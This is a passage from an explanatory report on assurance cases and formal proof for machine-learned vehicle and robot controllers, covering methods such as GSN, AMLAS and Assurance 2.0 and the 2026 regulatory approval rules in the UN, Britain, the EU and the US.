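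| Strategy | the way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Consider each way in which a proof about the model could fail to hold for the car |
| Solution | the evidence for a goal | The proof file and the network verifier's output |
| Context | information needed to interpret a goal or strategy | The definition of "dry motorway" |
| Assumption | a statement that the argument takes as true | No vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² |
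| Justification | the reason why a claim or step is acceptable | Why the list of possible failures is complete |

Arrows lead from the top goal through strategies to smaller goals, and from those to solutions. The other three elements sit at the side, where they are easy to overlook. Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example whose top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe. The argument addresses each hazard in turn but only assumes that the list of hazards is complete. If the team missed a hazard, the system could be unsafe even if every goal below the top one were true.

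### AMLAS, a method for learned components

A team that has built a good argument for one component will want to reuse it for the next. GSN patterns make this possible by leaving blanks to fill in, although Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They present AMLAS, a method from the University of York with argument patterns for six stages of developing a learned component:

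1. Scope: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what environment.
2. Requirements: translate these into terms that developers can measure, such as how closely a box must fit around a pedestrian in an image.
3. Data: show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Learning: record the design decisions and test the candidate networks.
5. Verification: check the chosen network independently, on situations that the developers did not use.
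6. Deployment: test the component inside the whole system.

At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires two further arguments to support a formal proof. One must show that the formal model represents the network and its surroundings well enough, and the other that the proved property captures the intent of the requirement. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the argument for them to the wider system's case. An AMLAS case for the car's network could therefore be complete even if nobody had thought of drivers who cut in.

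The original method was meant mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers tested it in 1,000 random trials. A separate team, following a plan the developers had not seen, then ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

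| | Required | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed to meet two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage.

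A critical reviewer could have objected earlier. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, and many missions could be far over the limit even with an average of 15.94. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 58%. The separate team also checked a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle. The printed formulas for that check swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results agree with the trials, but a verification tool would not have detected such a mistake.

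### A case for the following car

Suppose a team has trained a small network that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, and has proved that its choices stay within the braking-distance envelope. Both networks in the 2025 highway study failed this check, so the example assumes a better network. The operating domain is dry motorways where the ego car can brake at 5 m/s² or more and no lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s². The top claim is that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead in this domain, and it rests on six sub-claims.

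| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement captures the hazard | hazard analysis, accident records | another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap | a requirement for cut-ins, with data on how often they happen |
| The model covers the real car | conformance checks against track recordings | worn or hot brakes deliver less than 5 m/s² | recordings with worn and hot brakes, and a lower guaranteed value |
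| The proof is correct | the physics proof and the network verifier's output | a bug in the network verifier | a second verifier, or a proof certificate |
| The deployed network is the verified one | checksums, build records | the car's chip rounds differently, or uses compressed weights | verification of the compressed network with the chip's arithmetic |
| The assumptions are monitored | fault-injection tests of the monitor | the gap sensor has a steady error that the monitor can't see | an independent second sensor |
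| The remaining risk is acceptable | simulation, road tests, comparison with human drivers | the tests took place in easier conditions than real use | a limited launch, with events agreed in advance that would stop it |

The proof establishes only the third sub-claim, and even that depends on the tools. The other sub-claims can still be in serious doubt when the proof is valid.

The safety proof assumes that the ego car can brake at 5 m/s². At 25 m/s and the smallest gap that the envelope allows, that gives the car just enough room to stop if the lead car makes an emergency stop. If the ego car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², a tenth less than assumed, it needs 69.4 m to stop instead of 62.5 m and hits the stationary lead car at 7.9 m/s (28 km/h).

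A steady sensor error can do similar damage without setting off the monitor. If the sensor reports a gap of 41 m when the true gap is 36 m, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² while the ego car coasts for half a second, the ego car hits the lead car at about 7 m/s.

A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead at the same speed puts the ego car outside the states that the proof covers. If that driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car cannot avoid a collision. Requiring the ego car to restore the gap quickly doesn't make the top claim true, so the team has to either weaken that claim or exclude cut-ins from the operating domain and explain how a car on a public motorway could stay within it.

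In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) identifies the same kinds of doubt about proved software in general, and Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about verified properties of learned models.

### Combining proofs, tests and judgement

A proof covers every run of the model, while tests cover some runs of the real car. Experts have to judge what neither can establish, such as whether next winter's traffic will resemble the traffic in the tests.

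Proof, measurement and judgement fit together best when the claim itself contains a probability. If the team has the 599 brake recordings needed for a 99% guarantee on the model, the proof supports the claim that the next stop will be collision-free with at least 99% probability. The remaining 1% comes entirely from the measurements, so a better proof would not reduce it. The team still has to judge whether the next stop will resemble the recorded ones.

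It is tempting to go further, give each of the six sub-claims a confidence number and multiply them. If experts are 95% sure of each, the product is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

This is correct only if the doubts are independent. If they share a single cause, the sub-claims are true or false together and the right figure is 95%. If no two doubts can be justified at once, they add up to 30% and leave 70% confidence.

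Multiplying also lets a team raise the result by leaving out a sub-claim. If the team deletes the one about monitoring, the product rises to 0.774, even though nobody has learned anything new about the car.

Treating doubts as independent is more dangerous when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose a simulation study and a proof each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both mislead. But if half of each 10% comes from a brake model that both use, the chance is about 5%.

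*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore calculates confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse the sub-claims are. Someone still has to supply the numbers and decide what total is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby's framework leaves such thresholds to practitioners. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. For the car, the table of defeaters is more informative to a regulator than the figure of 0.735, because it shows which parts of the case to examine.

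### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

A defeater can attack a claim or the evidence for it. A recording in which hot brakes reach only 4.5 m/s² is a "rebutting" defeater, because it shows that the model does not cover the real car. A discovery that all the recordings come from new cars is an "undercutting" defeater, because the model may still cover older cars, but the recordings don't show that it does. Yu and colleagues describe an extension of GSN that can represent both kinds.

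Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters central to building an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends building counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of a claim, to reduce confirmation bias. Arguments in the framework should also be as deductive as possible, so that the parent claim must be true if everything below it is. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains that "side claims" support this by stating why a step in the argument is valid. For the following car, the step from "no collision in the model" to "no collision on the road" needs the side claim that the model contains everything the real car can do, which critics can challenge once it is written down.

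In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge a finished case by its logic, its probabilities, its record of challenges and its residual risks. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no overlooked or unresolved doubt, or "defeater", could change the conclusion. The team can show that a known defeater is wrong, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it openly as a residual risk.

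It is less clear how to measure progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score such as 9|10, meaning that nine of ten defeaters are resolved. The score does not reflect how serious the defeaters are, so a team gets 9|10 whether its one unresolved defeater is the weak brakes or a spelling mistake in a test report.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) recommends that teams record more than a count. It reviews 46 papers, derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and turns them into a form with the headings who, what, when, where, why and how. For the weak brakes, the card would record who found the problem and in which version of the car, the temperatures at which it occurs, how severe a crash could be, what the team did about it, and what should reopen the question, such as a new supplier of brake pads. This record is most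 useful years later, when the engineers who knew the answers may have left.

### ScenicProver

Some tools assemble part of the argument automatically. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into components and gives each one a contract stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in Lean, a set of simulations or an explicit assumption. The tool combines the contracts, calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and produces an assurance case that traces the bound back to the evidence.

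The main example is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. The system uses the median of the three readings. Suppose the true distance is 40 m and the radar and laser are both accurate to within 1 m. Two of the three readings then lie between 39 and 41 m, so the median does too, whatever the camera's reading is.

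This argument covers the 35% of scenarios in which both guarantees apply. The simulations need to cover only the other 65%, so the same computing time gives a better bound. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and the proved part covers 53% of scenarios.

| | Simulation of the whole system, 8 hours | Proofs and simulation, 8 hours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake keeps its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% | 99.8% |
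| Drone keeps to its corridor | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the brake, 15 minutes with proofs gave a better bound than eight hours without them. Vin and colleagues wrote the brake's Lean proofs by hand, which took a long time, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs, so Claude Code could not make its task easier by proving weaker statements.

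The tool multiplies confidence levels on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption makes almost no difference here, because two levels of 99.9% multiply to 99.8001%, and the worst case under any dependence is 99.8%. The assumed inputs matter much more. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%, so more simulation couldn't raise the final bound above 99%. The simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, so the brake example doesn't test a neural network. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In the six-part case for the following car, that difference belongs to the sub-claim that the model covers the real car.

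### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes one version of a system, and most systems change. For the following car, the work depends on what changes.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | network verification, checksums, road tests | physics proof, brake recordings |
| New brakes | brake recordings, plus network verification if the guaranteed braking changes | physics proof, hazard analysis |
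| Driving in rain | hazard analysis, brake recordings, sensor tests, network verification | physics proof |

The physics proof remains valid in all three cases because it holds for any braking power. Even so, someone has to find every goal that depends on the old evidence, which is slow and error-prone in a long document.

Yan and colleagues automate part of this for robot software. Engineers first write each requirement in a restricted form of English, and a program turns it into a formal statement. Depending on the requirement, a model checker or a theorem prover then checks the statement against a model of the software, and the result goes into the assurance case. A model checker explores all possible behaviours of the model. The models are written in RoboChart, a language that describes robot software as state machines. The four case studies include a robot that removes screws and adapts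 to new types, and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. When the software changes, the case can be updated automatically, but when a requirement changes, an engineer has to reword it. For the following car, the method would suit the guard's switching logic better than its braking distances.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for keeping an assurance case current while the system is in use. Runtime monitors would reopen a goal when one of its assumptions fails or confidence in it drops below a threshold. After an update, the framework would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimate the cost of renewing the evidence for each. So far they have built only the design-phase part. It regenerates the GSN argument whenever the properties or results from the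 probabilistic model checker PRISM change, but engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand.

The framework's example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one dose rate and stops above a higher one to wait for retrieval. Automatic regeneration can keep the argument consistent with this design but can't identify problems with the design itself. A human reviewer might ask who will retrieve the robot, given that it stops where the radiation is high.

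### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this questioning. They gave four models four existing assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and asked the models to judge how understandable each case was, whether it followed the rules of GSN, whether it contained enough information and whether its argument withstood criticism. Using three styles of prompt and running each combination five times produced 960 reviews.

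The models' average ratings of the cases looked similar, mostly around the middle of the scale, but their individual ratings matched about as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

A human assessor then graded the reviews, with 1 as the best score. When the prompt gave step-by-step instructions, average scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 for informativeness and from 1.55 to 3.95 for usefulness. The models often criticised evidence in documents they had not seen. They also made factual errors. In the assurance case for a drug infusion pump, two different goals had the label G3 and only one of them lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support. DeepSeek-R1 performed best overall, but Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

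All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Access to the supporting documents would also help. But the grades assess only the comments the models made, and a regulator would care more about the serious flaws the models missed. Researchers could measure how often models miss flaws by planting known ones in a case and counting how many the models find.

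### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to go into service. They start from the claim that the system is safe and look for supporting evidence, so they may never look for evidence against it. Reviewers can't easily make up for this because they know the system less well. Yu and colleagues note that extracting the argument from a long case is so laborious that some reviewers mainly check the presentation.

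A systematic search for defeaters and counter-cases gives contrary evidence a place in the document. Defenders reply that this forces authors to argue against themselves, but a team under pressure can choose objections it knows it can answer. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters make it possible to game an audit and create false confidence. The search is more convincing when people with no stake in the launch carry it out, as the separate verification team did for the delivery vehicle.

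Critics also say there is little evidence that assurance cases have any benefit. The studies described here don't refute this, because they show that engineers can apply a method to an example, not that the method makes the resulting systems safer. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used assurance cases for decades, which defenders can cite as support, but these industries also have strict design rules and inspections, so their safety record doesn't reveal how much the cases contributed. *Assurance 2.0* itself says that cases have served traditional systems well but have floundered with autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

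Bloomfield worries that automation could make matters worse, since a tool can produce a fluent, consistent case that nobody involved fully understands. He proposes that decision-makers also write down what they personally understand about the system, its evidence and its risks, so that others can question them on it. An engineer who signs off the following car would then have to explain, without referring to the diagram, what happens if the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s². The proposal is a work in progress, and its effect on decisions is untested.

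## Getting learned driving and robot control approved

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules make the safety case the main document in an approval. Who judges the safety case, and how strictly, still depends on the country.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The forum adopted the same requirements in two votes because they fall under two international agreements. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, and a manufacturer whose car passes in one of these countries can sell it in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving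 cars, says UN*, 2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country runs its own process and may decline the rules if it explains why in writing. The American law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

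The rules cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road, even if the driver must take over on request. They don't cover ordinary adaptive cruise control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The following car therefore needs this approval only if its driver may look away. Supervised systems have their own rules and disputes. For example, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's supervised driving software unless Tesla removes the software's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Vimal's *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

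### What the safety case must contain

The manufacturer has to describe the operating domain, including the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the system can handle. It then presents claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, which includes identifying hazards and explaining how the design deals with them. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures that cover the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and independent audits.

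Sidley notes that the driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system must not cause a collision and must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid. The duty to reduce severity applies in states that a safety proof leaves out, such as when a driver cuts in 20 m ahead at 25 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the following car immediately brakes at 5 m/s², the difference in speed at impact is about 9 m/s. If it keeps its speed, the difference is over 15 m/s. The safety case therefore needs evidence about emergency braking even where no proof can rule out a crash.

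Manufacturers must combine three kinds of testing. For the following car, each could fill gaps left by the others.

| Testing | What it can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | emergency stops from thousands of gaps and speeds | whether the simulated brakes behave like real ones |
| Track | real stops with hot, worn or wet brakes | how often other drivers cut in |
| Road | sensor errors and ordinary traffic | emergencies too rare to meet during the tests |

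A late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' regulation tracker, *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. The 2025 highway study shows why this is necessary, because its simulator produced crashes that disappeared with finer time steps.

The authority reviews the safety case and the management system, judges whether the test methods are suitable, and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

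After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, store safety-relevant data and report to the authority. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on trends.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashes, most alarms from the indicator could still be false. It is better suited to spotting a worsening trend across a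 fleet than to judging a single car.

### Where formal proof fits

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, does not mention formal verification when it lists the draft's contents in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Neither does Sidley in its account, nor GlobalAutoRegs in its summary of the guidance that accompanies the rules. The forum may adopt this guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

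On these accounts, a manufacturer doesn't need a proof but can include one as evidence in the safety case. It would then have to persuade the authority that the proof is relevant, though there is no agreed procedure for judging it. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is sufficient, so a proof would not replace testing.

A proof is most useful when it narrows what the tests must establish. For a car following another, it reduces a question about every possible emergency stop to questions about braking power, reaction time and sensor accuracy, which a team can measure on a track.

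### Great Britain: careful and competent driving

In Great Britain, the transport secretary makes a second decision after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the secretary authorises a vehicle for self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Many parts of the Act are not yet in force, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles in Great Britain*.

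The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles to guide this decision, and the consultation on them closed in September. Among other things, the principles require vehicles to anticipate hazards, behave predictably, adapt to the weather and stay within their operating domain. The minimum standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

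The department decided against a numerical target because British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers, and crash figures become available only after authorisation, too late to inform it. The department prefers to assess behaviour, much as a driving examiner does.

A controller can be provably safe and still fail this assessment. At 25 m/s, the braking-distance envelope lets the following car coast at a gap of 40.94 m, which is about 36 m of clear road, or 1.4 seconds of travel. The Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on faster roads, which is 50 m at this speed, and the first draft principle is to drive in accordance with the Code. The envelope relies on a reaction time of half a second, which most human drivers can't match. Engineers could add the two-second gap as another requirement and verify both, but they would also have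 to specify what the car should do after someone cuts in.

### The EU regulation and Eriksson's criticism

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) was the EU's first framework for approving fully automated vehicles. At first, it covered only small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

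The valet parking rules are unusually strict because they require the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel, even if they suddenly cross its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the manufacturer chooses the car's maximum speed for each kind of car park.

This requirement is well suited to proof. Suppose a person can step out from behind a pillar 5 m ahead, and the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². From speed v, it needs

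0.5v + v²/10

metres to stop. That is exactly 5 m at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A manufacturer that allowed 30 km/h there could not meet the requirement with any controller. At 18 km/h or less, a proof could cover every position and walking speed, provided that the sensors detect the person in time.

Much more remains uncertain when regulators approve vehicles for public roads. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the 2022 regulation never resolves this uncertainty. The regulation limits where the vehicles may drive, requires tests of their overall behaviour in selected scenarios, and relies on road tests and surveillance after launch. In Eriksson's view, this approach removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

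The usual reply is that nobody can remove this uncertainty beforehand. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles*, argue that risk in open traffic can never be eliminated, and that the task is to justify calling the remaining risk reasonable. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, propose managing deployment so that the remaining risk stays acceptable while the uncertainty shrinks.

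The reply is convincing for some uncertainties but not for others. Before launch, a manufacturer can test how worn brakes perform on a track and use human-driven cars to record how often people cut in. Only deployment can show whether other drivers cut in more often once they learn that automated cars always give way. If a manufacturer leaves the brake tests until after launch, Eriksson's criticism applies in full.

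### Certification by the manufacturer

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects later. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under this system and asks for independent assessment. It also wants companies to report the miles driven under automation, because crash counts are hard to interpret without that figure.

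NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has listed the safety case as a possible chapter, with comments open until July 2027. California went further in April 2026, adopting rules that require a detailed safety case and let its motor vehicle department refuse or revoke permits, as Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues describe in *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*.

### The automotive standards

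Manufacturers build much of their evidence around technical standards. Four of them address different ways in which the following car could be unsafe.

| Standard | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | malfunctions of electronics and software | a faulty controller halves the brake pressure |
| ISO 21448 | harm without any malfunction | the camera misjudges the gap in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | weaknesses in data, training or the learned model | the training data contain almost no emergency stops |
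| UL 4600 | gaps in the safety case for an autonomous product | nobody has considered drivers who cut in |

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could still control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. In a car without an attentive driver, nobody inside can take control in time, which raises the rating. The standard recommends but doesn't require formal verification of individual software units at the two highest ratings. Such a proof shows only that a piece of code matches its specification, so it doesn't establish that the car is safe.

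ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four states by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes this model as an aid to reasoning about completeness. Engineers try to make known hazards harmless and to discover unknown ones, but a proof can help only with the known hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine-learning components. It covers their requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring, and calls for an argument that each component is safe enough for its role.

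UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case for the complete product must address and requires independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines it with ISO/TS 5083, newer guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. None of these documents makes a proof about a model sufficient for approval, but together they give an assessor a list of places to look for defeaters.

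### Robots

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in two parts, one on the robot itself and one on the workplace where it is installed. Its protective measures include speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before a person can reach it.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot's arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, then slows at a steady rate and stops after another 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 m, and the arm covers 0.1 m before it starts to slow and 0.15 m while slowing. The robot must therefore begin to react when the person is at least 0.89 m away, plus allowances for sensor error and an outstretched hand. This is the same argument as the one for braking distance, and it holds whatever learned policy moves the arm.

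The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 (a corrected date) and has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If a safety function depends on such behaviour, an independent body must assess it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, record data about its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time.

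Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function and put a conventional guard around the learned policy. However, a manufacturer could argue that the rule's wording doesn't cover a network that is trained once and then frozen, because it doesn't evolve while in use. An assessor could reply that the network's safety still depends on behaviour it learned in training.

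### The evidence in Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published the framework of its safety case, whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The framework covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and running the service. The evidence comes mainly from hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and driving on public roads.

Human drivers provide the benchmark. The Department for Transport notes that one operator compares its system with a model of an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used data from Waymo. In that study, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

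Insurance claims are useful evidence because people outside the company file them, so they don't depend on the company's judgement of what counts as a crash. But a company can only collect claims data after launch. Until then, a new developer has to rely on simulation, tests and its development process, and proofs could add most at this stage.

### How safe is enough?

Regulators broadly agree on a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, but not on how to measure one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance would let manufacturers either compare their system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, without treating either approach as better. Consumer Reports calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. Some respondents to the British government found the benchmark too low for machines that don't tire, while industry respondents objected that nobody has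 defined a higher one.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to make such rules more concrete: lawmakers can set metrics and checklists, or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The 2022 EU regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. This is stricter than the 2025 American death rate, which at 25 miles per hour is about 2.75 deaths per ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the EU figure through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

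A single average can also hide who bears the risk. If automated cars reduced deaths among car occupants from 100 to 60 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15, the total would fall by 35. The increase in cyclist deaths would still count against the cars under the draft British principles, which rule out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. A numerical target would therefore need separate limits for different road users, and each limit would take even longer to test.

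### Who answers for a failed assumption?

Suppose the company that supplies the driving software proves it safe for brakes that deliver 5 m/s² of deceleration. If the carmaker later switches to cheaper brake pads that deliver 4.5 m/s² when hot, the proof is still correct for the original brakes but no longer applies to the car.

The EU's valet parking rules make the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, whatever other companies are involved. This gives injured people and regulators one company to deal with. The manufacturer must also arrange with its suppliers for its safety management system to cover their work.

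Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model. Its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, also lists the drawbacks: requirements that are hard to divide, suppliers that withhold information, and unclear legal responsibility.

Separate approval would be safer if the supplier had to state its assumptions as measurable conditions. For example, the supplier should specify braking of "at least 5 m/s² at any permitted temperature" rather than "adequate brakes", because the carmaker can test the specific condition and has to report a change. Someone must also be responsible for assumptions about the rest of the world, such as how hard other drivers brake. The carmaker is best placed to do this because it chooses where the system may operate and sees the data from the whole fleet.

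### When does an update need a new proof?

California requires companies to amend their permits for various technical modifications, as Wilson and colleagues note. The Netherlands has proposed to the UN working group on AI that authorities instead approve a company's process for managing data, training, testing and changes, so that they would not have to approve every new version of a model. Supporters can point out that slow approval also delays safety fixes. But a sound process can still produce a bad network, and an update can put it into every car in a fleet within days. The European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

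Because of how the proof is structured, only the check on the network has to run again after retraining. In the highway study this took a few hours, so a company could repeat it for every release and block any version that fails. An authority could reasonably approve this process once instead of approving each release. If an update changes a camera network that nobody can verify, there is no equivalent check, and the authority has more reason to ask for new test results.

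### A verified guard around an unverified policy

Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions. Japan has asked the UN working group to identify the problems these end-to-end systems raise and decide whether the systems need their own requirements. According to Japan's paper, it is hard to understand how the systems make decisions, reproduce their results, and find the cause of an accident.

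Supporters of runtime guards, such as Hobbs and colleagues, would answer that nobody has to understand a policy that a verified guard can override. This argument is strong for collisions with the car ahead, but the UN rules cover the entire driving task, including obeying traffic rules and responding to emergency vehicles. If rear-end collisions made up a quarter of the serious crashes a policy would cause, a perfect guard against them would still leave the other three quarters.

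The argument is also much weaker if the guard measures the gap using the policy's own camera network instead of an independent radar. Keeping long gaps in dense traffic may encourage other drivers to cut in, which puts the car outside the states that the guard's proof covers.

An assessor can therefore accept the proof and still refuse to approve the vehicle. The decision depends on which hazards the guard covers, whether its sensors are independent of the policy's, and how often the guard has to intervene. For every hazard the guard doesn't cover, the manufacturer needs the same tests and road data as it would for a car without a guard.
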